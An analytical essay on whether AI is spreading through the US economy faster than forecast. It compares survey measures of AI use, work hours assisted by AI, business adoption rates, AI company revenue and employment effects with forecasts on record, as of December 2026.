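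Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, revised more selectively, moving strongly towards thinking that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion depends on a loop with three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. Davidson thinks the report is strong evidence for the first stage. It also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power stops extra labour from helping at all, but a shortage could still appear later. The more a reader doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up, the more they should conclude that AI was easier to improve than they had thought, which strengthens the case for the third stage.

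None of this is evidence about diffusion through the economy. METR measured scores on well-specified tasks and the use of AI inside one company whose staff build it. Its report can still change forecasts of societal impact by leading forecasters to expect later systems sooner. A forecaster who gives the fixed-lag and bottleneck models even odds, and who now expects AI that can do all white-collar work in 2027 instead of 2031, would move their average date of impact two years earlier.

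### From mathematics to everything else

On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason.

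The results were very strong evidence about AI's ability in mathematics. Most forecasters had thought them decades away or very unlikely, and there is little doubt that the capability is real, because a computer can check many of the proofs. How much the results should change forecasts about other fields depends on whether mathematics is unusually well suited to AI training. An AI system can practise millions of times on problems with checkable answers, but not on a business strategy or a year-long medical trial.

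Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to AI soon excelling at nearly everything, 20% to AI soon excelling only where answers are easy to check, and 60% to slow progress generally. Suppose also that the mathematical results had a 50% chance of occurring under each of the first two hypotheses and a 5% chance under the third. After seeing the results, the forecaster would give each of the first two about 43%. A forecaster who had never considered the second hypothesis, and had added its 20% to slow progress, would have raised "nearly everything" to 71% on the same evidence.

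AI research falls in between. Researchers can score many experiments automatically, but large ones are slow and expensive, and choosing which to run takes judgement. Mathematics therefore supports Patel's forecast for AI researchers more strongly than the forecast for every field by 2030, unless AI researchers of that quality quickly build systems that master the other fields. That is possible, but it depends on the feedback loop, and Davidson updated only moderately about that.

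In June 2025, Patel had given a different reason to expect a longer wait, arguing in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that language models are less useful than their test scores suggest because they do not learn on the job as a human employee does. Patel gave even odds on AI that could do so by 2032. A proof of a famous conjecture hardly bears on that objection, because a model can write the proof in one long session and remember nothing the next day. An office assistant that forgets every correction is frustrating to work with, however capable it is. Evidence that AI systems had begun to improve over months in the same job would be a better reason to forecast an earlier effect on ordinary work.

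## What observations would show that AI is spreading faster than expected?

An AI assistant that kept improving in the same job would affect ordinary work only once employers started using it. To tell whether adoption is faster than expected, a forecaster needs a numerical forecast, recorded in advance, to compare with later data. A few such forecasts exist for AI at work.

### Expectations on record

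The most useful observations concern the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to forecast this share. The median expert expected 8% at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030. The median member of the public expected 10% in 2030. The organisers plan to settle the question with estimates from a long-running national survey, using the midpoint if the published estimate is a range.

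If AI assisted with 9% of hours in 2027, that would exceed the experts' median forecast but wouldn't be much of a surprise. A quarter of the experts expected 15% or more, and the typical expert gave a one-in-four chance that the figure would be above 14%. Most of the panel would have reason to be surprised only if AI assisted with more than about 15% of hours.

Growth is hard to compare with the panel's forecasts because the baseline has changed. Murphy and colleagues told the panel that AI assisted with 2% of hours in September 2024, but after a later revision of the survey's method, the comparable figure is about 4.1%. The panel's forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 looks like no growth beside the revised figure, but it was a forecast that use would double. A panelist who reached 8% for 2027 by quadrupling the baseline would have forecast about 16% from the revised figure, while one who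 simply thought 8% was plausible would have kept it. If the result is 12%, we will not know whether it is above or below what the panel expected.

The median economist in Karger and colleagues' study expected AI to assist with 8.0% of hours in 2030 if AI progress is slow, 12.9% if it is moderate and 24.2% if it is rapid. Weighting these figures by the probabilities the economists gave the three scenarios yields about 12.6%. A result of 15% would therefore mean that AI was spreading faster than the economists expected but more slowly than the expert panel expected.

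The economists' forecasts of AI use depend much more on capability than their growth forecasts do. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% adds only a third of a percentage point to expected growth, but it raises the expected share of AI-assisted hours from 12.6% to about 17.5%. An early milestone is therefore a fair reason for an economist to expect more use of AI, even if their growth forecast stays the same.

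Whether heavy use of AI is a sign of fast diffusion depends on how it compares with the forecast for the capabilities that actually arrived. Suppose AI assists with 20% of hours in 2030. If AI progress was slow, people took up a modest technology two and a half times as widely as the economists expected. If progress was rapid, 20% is below their forecast, and firms were slower than expected to use what was available.

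### An early start or a shorter lag

Adoption can also run ahead of a forecast simply because it began early. Suppose a forecaster expected a general-purpose assistant to arrive in 2030 and reach 10% of work hours in 2033. Instead, it arrives in 2025 and reaches 10% in 2028. AI use is five years ahead of the forecast because the assistant arrived five years early, but adoption still took three years, as the forecaster expected.

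If AI had reached 10% in 2026, a year after the assistant arrived, the lag itself would have been shorter. This matters most for future systems, because a shorter lag, unlike an ordinary lag that began early, is a reason to expect them to spread faster too.

To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster has to compare how widely each capability was used the same length of time after it became available. That is hard with present surveys because they cover generative AI as a whole. They count both a worker who has drafted emails with a chatbot since 2023 and one who handed a week's bookkeeping to an agent yesterday as users, although the first capability is four years old and the second went on sale in 2025. Measuring the lag for agents would require a separate survey question, ideally with the same wording for several years.

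### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Use grows quickly in proportion to its small base, then slows as fewer potential users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls steadily as use approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = r × (1 − current share ÷ ceiling).

Here r is the rate at which use would grow if the ceiling were very far away.

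Imagine two futures in which AI assists with 3% of work hours in 2024 and that share is initially growing at a rate of 0.5 a year. In one, AI can eventually help with 20% of hours, and in the other with 60%. (For both to start at 0.5, r has to be 0.59 in the first and 0.53 in the second.)

| Year | Share of hours if the ceiling is 20% | Share if the ceiling is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
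| 2025 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 2026 | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| 2028 | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| 2030 | 17% | 33% |

After two years the curves are about 0.6 percentage points apart. If survey estimates are typically off by a point in either direction, a reading of exactly 7.9% is only about 1.2 times as likely under the higher ceiling as under the lower one. By 2028 the gap is five points, which is large enough to detect despite errors of that size.

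The growth rates under the two ceilings diverge a little sooner than the levels do. In 2026 the share is growing at a rate of 0.37 a year under the low ceiling and 0.46 under the high one. But a growth rate is harder to measure than a level because it combines the errors of two survey estimates. A forecaster who sees four years of rapid growth can tell that AI began spreading quickly, but can infer almost nothing about where its spread will level off.

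Experts disagree about how widely generative AI can spread, for reasons that early data cannot address. Some members of Murphy and colleagues' panel argued that clerks, bartenders and plumbers have little use for it, which limits its spread. Others replied that a construction worker could use it for safety checks and planning. One of them cited research estimating that software built on language models could speed up roughly half of all tasks.

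Estimates of what AI could do in each job don't reliably predict how many people will use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these "exposure scores" with a survey of actual use. The scores accounted for from 5% to 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores implied, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Usually, fewer than half of the people who did a given task used AI for it. Use could therefore rise a good deal without any improvement in AI if the others copied their colleagues.

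A better model or a useful robot could also raise the ceiling on adoption, and the data would then show adoption accelerating again just as the old curve was levelling off.

### Faster than the computer?

A forecaster who has no earlier prediction to check against can compare AI's spread with that of an earlier technology. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares generative AI with the personal computer and the internet. In October 1984, the US government began asking people whether they used a computer for their job. Bick and colleagues asked more than 10,000 Americans nearly the same question about generative AI in August and November 2024.

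Generative AI and personal computers spread at similar speeds at work. About 27% of workers used generative AI for their job two years after the release of ChatGPT, and 25% used a computer for their job three years after the release of the IBM PC. Outside work, 34% of adults under 65 used generative AI, compared with 5% for computers. Counting use both at work and outside it, 39% of these adults used generative AI after two years, while about 20% of Americans used the internet after the same length of time.

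Bick and colleagues think cost is a likely reason for the gap outside work, since people could try ChatGPT for free on devices they already owned. Equal adoption at work also does not imply equal benefit, because an employer who bought a PC in 1984 must have expected it to be worth the price, while a worker can try a free chatbot and lose only a few minutes if it doesn't help.

The comparison also depends on when the clock starts. A St. Louis Fed article of the same name dates the PC from the IBM PC, which sold more than a million units, and generative AI from ChatGPT, the first generative AI model to sell a million subscriptions. It dates the internet from April 1995, when the American government opened its network to commercial traffic. According to the article, the dates were chosen partly by asking ChatGPT.

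Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, PCs took seven years to reach a quarter of workers, rather than the three years counted from the IBM PC, and AI looks much faster. But anyone who counts from those earlier machines should arguably count AI from 2020, when OpenAI first offered outside developers access to GPT-3. AI then took four years, which is a year longer than PCs took counting from the IBM PC. Another problem is that the 1984 question covered every kind of computer, so a clerk at a terminal connected to a mainframe would have said yes even if the office had never bought a PC.

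With margins this thin, ordinary revisions can change the conclusion. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) raised the estimated share of adults using AI in late 2024 from 39% to 45%, and the upper estimate for the share of hours assisted by AI from 5% to 7%. It found that AI had spread faster at work than the PC, whereas the earlier version had found that they spread equally fast.

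How often people use AI also matters. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that the share of Americans using ChatGPT every week rose from 10% to 30% in about six months, far faster than earlier technologies spread, but only 7.4% were using it daily in March 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that the figures for earlier technologies count households, while those for ChatGPT count individuals. This probably makes the earlier technologies seem to have spread faster than they did, since a family of four with one computer counts as an adopting household.

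Even if AI clearly spread faster than the PC did, that would be weak evidence about when the economy will change, because computers spread through offices long before they raised productivity much.

### Evidence that separates fast from ordinary diffusion

The earliest observations tend to be equally likely whether AI is spreading quickly or at an ordinary pace. The table below lists observations by how well they distinguish the two, starting with the best, and gives rough timings.

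| Evidence | What it measures | How soon it appears | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and employment at firms that adopted AI, compared with similar firms that did not | Effects of use | Two to five years | Better-run firms adopting first |
| Reorganised jobs | Whether employers have changed who does what | One to five years | Cost-cutting that managers attribute to AI |
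| Repeated spending without subsidies | Whether AI is worth its full cost to customers | One to two years, after renewals | Fashion; a few very large customers |
| Share of work hours | Depth of adoption | Months | Reworded surveys; a change in who responds |
| National statistics | Total effect on the economy | Five years or more, unless the effect is very large | Interest rates, recessions, an ageing population |
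| Regular use | Breadth of adoption | Months | Free access; AI built into existing software |
| Sign-ups | Curiosity | Days or weeks | Promotions; duplicate accounts |
| Demonstrations | Capability | Immediately | A favourable choice of task |

Demonstrations rank last because they are not evidence of how fast AI is spreading. Sign-ups are only slightly better, because a free product with good publicity can gain millions of accounts in a week, and many of those people will not come back. Such a surge is consistent with any theory of how societies adopt technology.

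Regular use is more informative, but software companies can raise it without anyone deciding to adopt AI. As one of Murphy and colleagues' panellists put it, "you don't 'go to AI', your software already has AI." If a word processor starts suggesting sentences, its users may truthfully report in a survey that they use AI every day.

The figure also depends on who answers. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) lists estimates for November 2025 that range from 41%, the share of individuals who use generative AI for work, to 78%, the share of the labour force at firms that have adopted some form of AI. If one department uses AI, the firm's entire staff can count towards the second figure. Managers may also not know what their employees use, and people of every rank may give the answer that makes them look better. One adoption series changed its method in late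 2025, so a difference between figures from before and after may reflect the new method rather than a change in behaviour.

### Hours and money

The share of hours is the best early measure because it distinguishes a person who asks a chatbot one question a week from a person who works with one all day. But a figure like 4.1% makes the measure look much more exact than it is. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming explain that respondents only choose a range: under 15 minutes a day, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. The researchers combine these answers with days worked to get a lower and an upper bound, and report the midpoint.

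For someone who works five eight-hour days and uses AI for 55 minutes on each, the bounds are 1.25 and 5 hours a week, so the midpoint is about 3.1 hours, or 8% of working hours. If this person starts using AI for 65 minutes a day, the bounds become 5 and 20 hours and the midpoint 12.5 hours, or 31%. Ten extra minutes a day have quadrupled the recorded use, but a further increase to three and a half hours a day would not change it. These jumps partly average out over thousands of people, but if many users are close to an hour a day, a small change in habits can look like a surge in use.

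The measure may fail altogether as AI gets better. One panellist described a legal brief that takes five hours to write and asked how to count it once AI can produce it in 30 minutes. If a lawyer with a 40-hour week used AI throughout the five hours, AI assisted with 12.5% of the week. If the brief takes only half an hour and the lawyer spends the time saved on work without AI, the figure drops to 1.25%, even though AI is now doing more. The same would happen with an agent that works all night after two minutes of instructions. A plateau in assisted hours could therefore mean that people have stopped adopting AI, or that they have moved from working with it to handing work over to it.

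Spending does not have this problem, because customers pay for both the agent's overnight work and the lawyer's half hour. But AI companies can sell below cost while investors cover the losses. If a customer pays $20 a month for a service that costs $60 to provide, the purchase shows only that the service is worth at least $20 to the customer. Outsiders rarely know the cost, so it is most useful to watch how customers respond when prices rise or usage allowances are cut. If a firm renews for a third year after its price has tripled, that is good evidence that AI has become part of its work. Total revenue is less useful unless companies also report how many customers it comes from.

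### Changes inside firms

A company that reorganises a department around AI shows more commitment than one using a free trial, because the change costs money to make and to reverse. For example, an insurer might stop having one person draft claims letters and another check them, and instead have one person supervise a system that does both. The need for this kind of reorganisation slowed electrification, so seeing it early would be direct evidence against a long lag. The productivity J-curve implies that the costs should appear before the benefits.

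Researchers can look for faster adoption in job advertisements, staffing ratios and firms' written procedures. Company announcements are weaker evidence, because a firm that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI is the reason for its job cuts. If the firm had handed the work to AI, its output should not fall after the staff leave, and at least one remaining employee's job should include supervising the system.

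Evidence is stronger when researchers can trace an effect to particular firms, because comparing firms removes the influence of anything that affected them all. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and they passed 5% in 2023. Expensive borrowing discourages hiring, especially at technology companies, whose staff are also heavy users of AI, so either interest rates or AI could explain a fall in hiring after 2022. Suppose junior hiring fell by 15% at firms that adopted AI and by 10% at similar firms that did not. Interest rates could explain a 10% fall in both groups, leaving five percentage points that AI may have caused.

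Karger and colleagues describe American research that found employment falling among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI. If AI caused the decline, we would expect a larger one at firms that used it.

The comparison can still mislead in either direction. Firms that adopt early are often better managed and would have grown faster anyway. AI could also reduce hiring at firms that don't use it, if they lose business to rivals that do or if their managers expect to need fewer junior staff soon. Both groups of firms would then cut jobs, and the comparison would understate the effect of AI.

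### Why national statistics come late

Most people care about growth and unemployment, but these are poor early evidence because so much else affects them. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) projects that AI will raise US productivity by 1.5% by 2035, adding an average of about 0.15 percentage points to growth each year, with the largest effect in the early 2030s.

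Suppose productivity growth varies at random from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that economists know exactly what it would average without AI. For an effect to stand out from the noise by two standard errors, they would need

years of data = (2 ÷ effect in points)².

An effect on growth of 0.15 points would take 178 years to detect, while an effect of 0.5 points would take 16 years and an effect of 2 points would take one year. These figures assume that economists know what growth would have been without AI. In practice they don't, so they would need longer.

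Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describe outcomes at both ends of this range. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment, which would be indistinguishable from an ordinary year. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Ordinary growth figures in 2030 would therefore rule out the extreme scenario, but not any of the milder ones.

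Narrower statistics can be more useful if someone has forecast them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the median expert on its panel expects the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. A 5% fall would be well below that forecast. A recession could also cause such a fall, but it would usually reduce construction and factory jobs too, so a fall only in white-collar jobs would be clearer evidence that AI was the cause.

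### Several measures against one record

A single measure provides only limited evidence that AI is spreading faster than expected, however extreme the figure. Suppose the share of AI-assisted hours has a 60% chance of running far ahead of forecasts if AI is spreading quickly, and a 10% chance if it is spreading as expected, because a reworded survey or a period of free access could raise it. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises a forecaster's belief in fast diffusion from 20% to 60%. An even higher figure would add little evidence, because a badly reworded question can produce a huge jump as easily as a moderate one.

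Suppose that renewals at full price are also far ahead of forecasts, with the same probabilities, and that no single flaw would affect both measures. The combined ratio is 6 × 6 = 36, and the forecaster's probability rises to 90%. If one cause could explain both results, such as a provider's price cut that raises both sign-ups and regular use, the extra measure adds much less evidence.

Records are also easy to find in small groups. In Bick and colleagues' quarterly data, the share of scientists' hours that AI assisted went from 3.2% to 6.1% to 12.7%, then down to 10.1%, in four consecutive quarters ending in mid-2026. A reporter could have written that spring that scientists' use of AI had quadrupled in six months. But scientists are only about 1% of American workers, so a survey of 5,000 adults would include perhaps 35 of them. In a group that size, one person going from 55 to 65 minutes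 of AI use a day raises the average share by about 0.7 points.

Measures of AI adoption that look independent may share the same source of error. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of workers using AI, the share of hours it assists and the time it saves have all risen, and calls this a coherent story. But all three measures come from the same respondents, who estimate their own time savings, and people who do not use AI count as zero for assisted hours. If the survey began to attract more technology enthusiasts, all three measures would rise without any change in the country as a whole.

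In 2024, Bick and colleagues checked whether their sample was representative by putting their questions to a different online panel. In that panel, 40.7% of adults reported using AI, compared with 39.6% in their own survey. Their figure for ChatGPT use was also close to one from the Pew Research Center, which recruits people by postal address and includes those without internet access. These checks make an unrepresentative sample less likely, but respondents could still misjudge the hours they report.

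AI companies' usage records don't depend on people's memories, but they have errors of their own. Bick and colleagues compared their 2026 survey with classified chats from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found that the correlations between the four sources on which tasks people use AI for were all below 0.4. More than 15% of the OpenAI chats were classified as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. The software that sorted the chats could identify editing but not that the user was, for example, a lawyer finishing a contract, so a rise in "editing" in such data could come from almost any profession.

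The most persuasive evidence would combine sources that have no common reason to be wrong, such as workers' descriptions of their week, contract renewals at full price, and payroll records from firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. Disagreement among these sources would help show how AI is spreading. If spending soared while the number of users stayed flat, a small group of customers would be using AI much more intensively. If the number of users soared but payrolls and procedures stayed the same, AI would be spreading widely without yet changing how firms work.

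## Is AI spreading faster than expected as of December 2026?

By late 2026, AI companies were earning far more than most forecasters had expected, but people were using AI for roughly the expected share of their work. Effects on jobs and productivity were small, as most forecasters had expected. These findings can all be true at once. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that general-purpose technologies have often brought better and cheaper tools first, then adoption and investment by firms, and only later a measurable change in productivity and work.

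### Why surveys gave 18%, 41% and 78%

At the end of 2025, three American surveys put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by the economist Jeffrey Allen, compares them. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. In Bick and colleagues' quarterly survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior executives about their firms and weighted each firm by its number of employees, so its 78% is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere in the firm.

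Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have 10 workers each and don't use AI. The tenth has 910 workers, and 400 of them use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 40% of workers use it, and 91% of workers have an employer that uses it. American employment is also concentrated in a small share of firms. About 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers.

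Allen thinks these differences in what each survey counts are the most important reason for the gap, but they leave much of it unexplained. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting the Bureau's survey answers by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%. That accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two business surveys.

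Question wording probably accounts for much of the rest. The Census Bureau originally designed its question to capture significant use, so a manager may still answer no if staff only use a chatbot to tidy up their emails. Executives, however, may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

The 32% is also hard to reconcile with the worker survey. Anyone who uses AI for their job works somewhere that uses AI, so the share of workers at AI-using firms should be at least as high as the share who use it themselves, but it is nine points lower. The surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, but the most likely explanation is that many businesses that answered no have employees who use AI. The Census figure is closer to the share of firms that consider their use of AI worth reporting.

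### More firms, and then fewer workers

The share of firms using AI has risen steadily since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census results, gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025 and 24.6% for early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau then changed its question again, after an executive order, to ask businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI". The first two results with the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have made little difference.

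AI use grew fastest at large firms. Willison's averages for firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October, while the average for firms with one to four employees reached 23%.

The level of AI use in health care is surprising, because Andreessen had named health care as an industry where the law forbids rapid change. Kent Applied reports that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October, three percentage points more than businesses in general. But the sector's lead has narrowed over the year, and nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. The figures also count a clinic with one transcription tool the same as a hospital that has reorganised its wards. They therefore show that health care businesses are using AI, but provide little evidence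 about whether health care will change quickly.

The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which provides a forecast for this measure. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20% to 23% said yes, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November is at least two points higher.

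On average, firms' predictions of AI use were within two points of actual use, though they were much worse in some industries, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. They found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and most recently close to what they expected. According to their figures, reported by TechInformed, firms in late 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI by the following spring, and just over 21% were.

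The worker survey is harder to interpret. The share of workers using generative AI for work fell from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0% in the fourth, then rose every quarter to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. In August 2026 it fell to 40.5%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Eric Brown (2026) writes in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* that he has not read an explanation for the August fall.

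Chance is unlikely to explain the fall of 4.7 percentage points. The tracker combines nine surveys with over 40,000 respondents in total, or about 4,500 each. If three-quarters of them have jobs, the standard error of the change between two surveys is about 1.2 percentage points. Adjusting the sample to match the population makes the error larger, perhaps by half, but a drop of this size would still be unusual. Either the mix of respondents changed, they understood the question differently, or some workers stopped using AI.

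A widespread retreat would be surprising, because the share of firms using AI rose from 20.6% to 23.2% between May and late August. A similar false alarm occurred in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. AI use at those companies has risen all year under the broader question that the Census Bureau introduced two months after the chart.

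Surveys give different answers on whether weekly AI use had passed a third of workers in early 2026. In February 2026, Gallup asked 23,717 American employees how often they used AI in their role. Half used it at least occasionally over a year, and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. In May, 39.2% of the workers in Bick and colleagues' survey had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to the FRED Blog.

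None of the forecasts discussed so far was for the share of workers who use AI. The personal computer provides a rough substitute. The two were about level when a quarter of workers used each, but according to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that computers took. If AI needed about three and a half years, computers needed about ten. Starting AI's clock with GPT-3 in 2020 would bring its time to about six years, so AI would still be ahead. (The August reading put it back below 44%.)

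The 78% figure has no direct update. When Allen wrote the note in April, the Atlanta Fed had asked its executives about AI only once. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a survey McKinsey ran in May and June, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI for something. It covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, and more than a third worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Because the two surveys sampled different groups, the difference between 78% and nearly 90% doesn't measure growth.

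### How much of the work AI assists

Most firms that use AI do not use it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Most respondents were chief executives, chief financial officers or senior finance managers, who may have fewer chances to use AI in their work than programmers do.

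In four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues looked up the ten most important tasks for each respondent's occupation in a government database, then asked which of these the person did and which they used AI to help with. They described adoption as "widespread but shallow". They reported that more than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% had at least half. Among tasks, more than 40% had at least a fifth of the people who did them using AI for the work, but fewer than 3% had at least half.

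"Shallow" here means that many people doing the same work don't use AI for it. The survey recorded only whether a person used AI for a task, so an analyst who asked it one question about a report counts the same as one who had it write the whole report. The results therefore describe how widely AI is used within each occupation more than how heavily each person uses it. Use is spread across many tasks, and the ten most common tasks account for 22% of AI use in the survey. Rates are highest in data analysis, interpretation and writing, and lowest in manual work or direct contact with people.

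The best measure of depth remains the share of work hours that AI assists. It rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 5.3% in August. Murphy and colleagues' expert panel expected 4% at the end of 2025 and 8% at the end of 2027. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those points would give 4.6% in May 2026 and about 5% in August, so the second-quarter figure was far ahead of the panel's forecast and the August figure was slightly ahead.

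But the panel had expected use to double by the end of 2025, from a baseline that later proved too low. On the corrected figures, use rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. Use is therefore slightly higher than the panel expected, though it has grown much less than expected.

The fall in August also makes the 2027 forecast very uncertain. If the May figure was right and assisted hours keep growing as they did over the previous eighteen months, they will reach about 10% of work hours by the end of 2027. If the August figure was right and they grow at the average rate since late 2024, they will reach about 6.5%. The panel's 8% lies between the two. In *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a thinly traded play-money market on the same question, the most popular range was 5% to 10%, at 38%, but the higher ranges combined had a slightly higher probability.

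The fall may have happened because people moved from working with AI to handing work over to it. The time workers said AI saved them barely changed, from 2.2% of work hours to 2.1%, so they reported more time saved per hour of use. But this shift would not explain why fewer people reported using AI at all. With figures this small, rounding and the same change in respondents could also produce the pattern.

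Surveys of companies suggest that fully handing work over to AI agents is still uncommon. Brown cites a Wharton business school report in which two-thirds of departments said they used AI agents, but only 17% let an agent finish a task without a person approving each step. In a survey by Genpact, 79% of large enterprises said they had agents in production, and 15% had fully tied their AI investment to profit and loss. Genpact sells AI agents, so the 79% figure may be too high.

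### Revenue has outrun use

Revenue is the clearest case of AI running ahead of forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Redwood Research's forecast was that AI companies would reach about $100 billion by May 2027, ten months after these two passed that level.

These totals don't show how much of the money comes from businesses, but a good deal of it probably does. A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year, so producing $100 billion would take more than 400 million subscribers. Unless that many people were paying, much of the revenue must have come from companies, software developers and people on more expensive plans.

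Payment records confirm that many businesses buy AI, but they cover an unusual group of firms. Ramp, an American company with a platform for business spending, checks which of its customers paid for an AI product each month. Benaich reports that 55.9% did in September 2026, in an index covering more than 85,000 businesses. Only about 24% of firms in the Census Bureau's representative survey said they had used AI that month, so St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) goes too far in describing Ramp's figure as more than half of all businesses. Ramp's records also miss free tools and purchases made outside Ramp, and they don't show whether anybody uses the subscription.

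AI companies' revenue rose sharply during 2026, but the share of work hours in which Americans use AI changed little. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion. Seven months later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had more than three times that. Over roughly the same period, American workers reported using AI for 5.7% of their work hours, then 6.3%, then 5.3%.

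Part of the difference may be geographic, since the revenue figure is worldwide and the hours figure covers only the United States. The rest probably comes from heavier use by a small share of customers and from agents that run unattended. Allen raises a similar possibility, that heavy use in a few areas such as software engineering could be enough to justify the investment in AI. If so, forecasters were less wrong about how many people would use AI than about how much a few customers would spend on it.

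Spending by AI's suppliers is even larger, but it is weaker evidence that AI is spreading. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion in 2025, or about 1.31% of US GDP, including $131 billion in the fourth quarter. Not all of this spending was for AI, and the AI portion reflects the customer demand these companies expect later, which they could be wrong about.

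### Small effects on jobs and productivity

Reported time savings from AI rose from 1.6% of work hours in late 2024 to 2.1% in August 2026. If workers turned every saved hour into extra output, that increase would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This is a rough upper limit on AI's contribution through the workers who use it, and it leaves out whatever agents produce on their own. With the random variation assumed earlier, economists would need more than forty years of data to detect an effect that small.

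In a Federal Reserve staff paper from November 2026, Carollo and colleagues reach a similar view from the existing research. They describe AI's effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They think the effect on productivity has also been small. They completed most of this analysis in June.

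In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

The Census Bureau has asked businesses twice how AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers:

| Survey period | AI increased employment | AI decreased employment | No change |
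|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

In the first survey, 5.4% reported a change when only about 5% of all firms used AI, so the percentages probably refer only to firms that use AI. That makes the result stronger, because firms that don't use AI would nearly all report no change. AI use grew a lot between the two surveys, but the balance between hiring and cutting hardly moved. However, the answers depend on managers knowing why their headcount changed, and a firm that stopped replacing people who left might not attribute the change to AI.

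Executives expect this to change. On average, Yotzov and colleagues' respondents expected AI to raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% and its output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to reduce its employment by 0.7%. They therefore expected about half of the productivity gain to come from fewer jobs rather than more output. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. These forecasts can't be checked until around the end of 2028, and executives who have seen no effect so far are mostly guessing.

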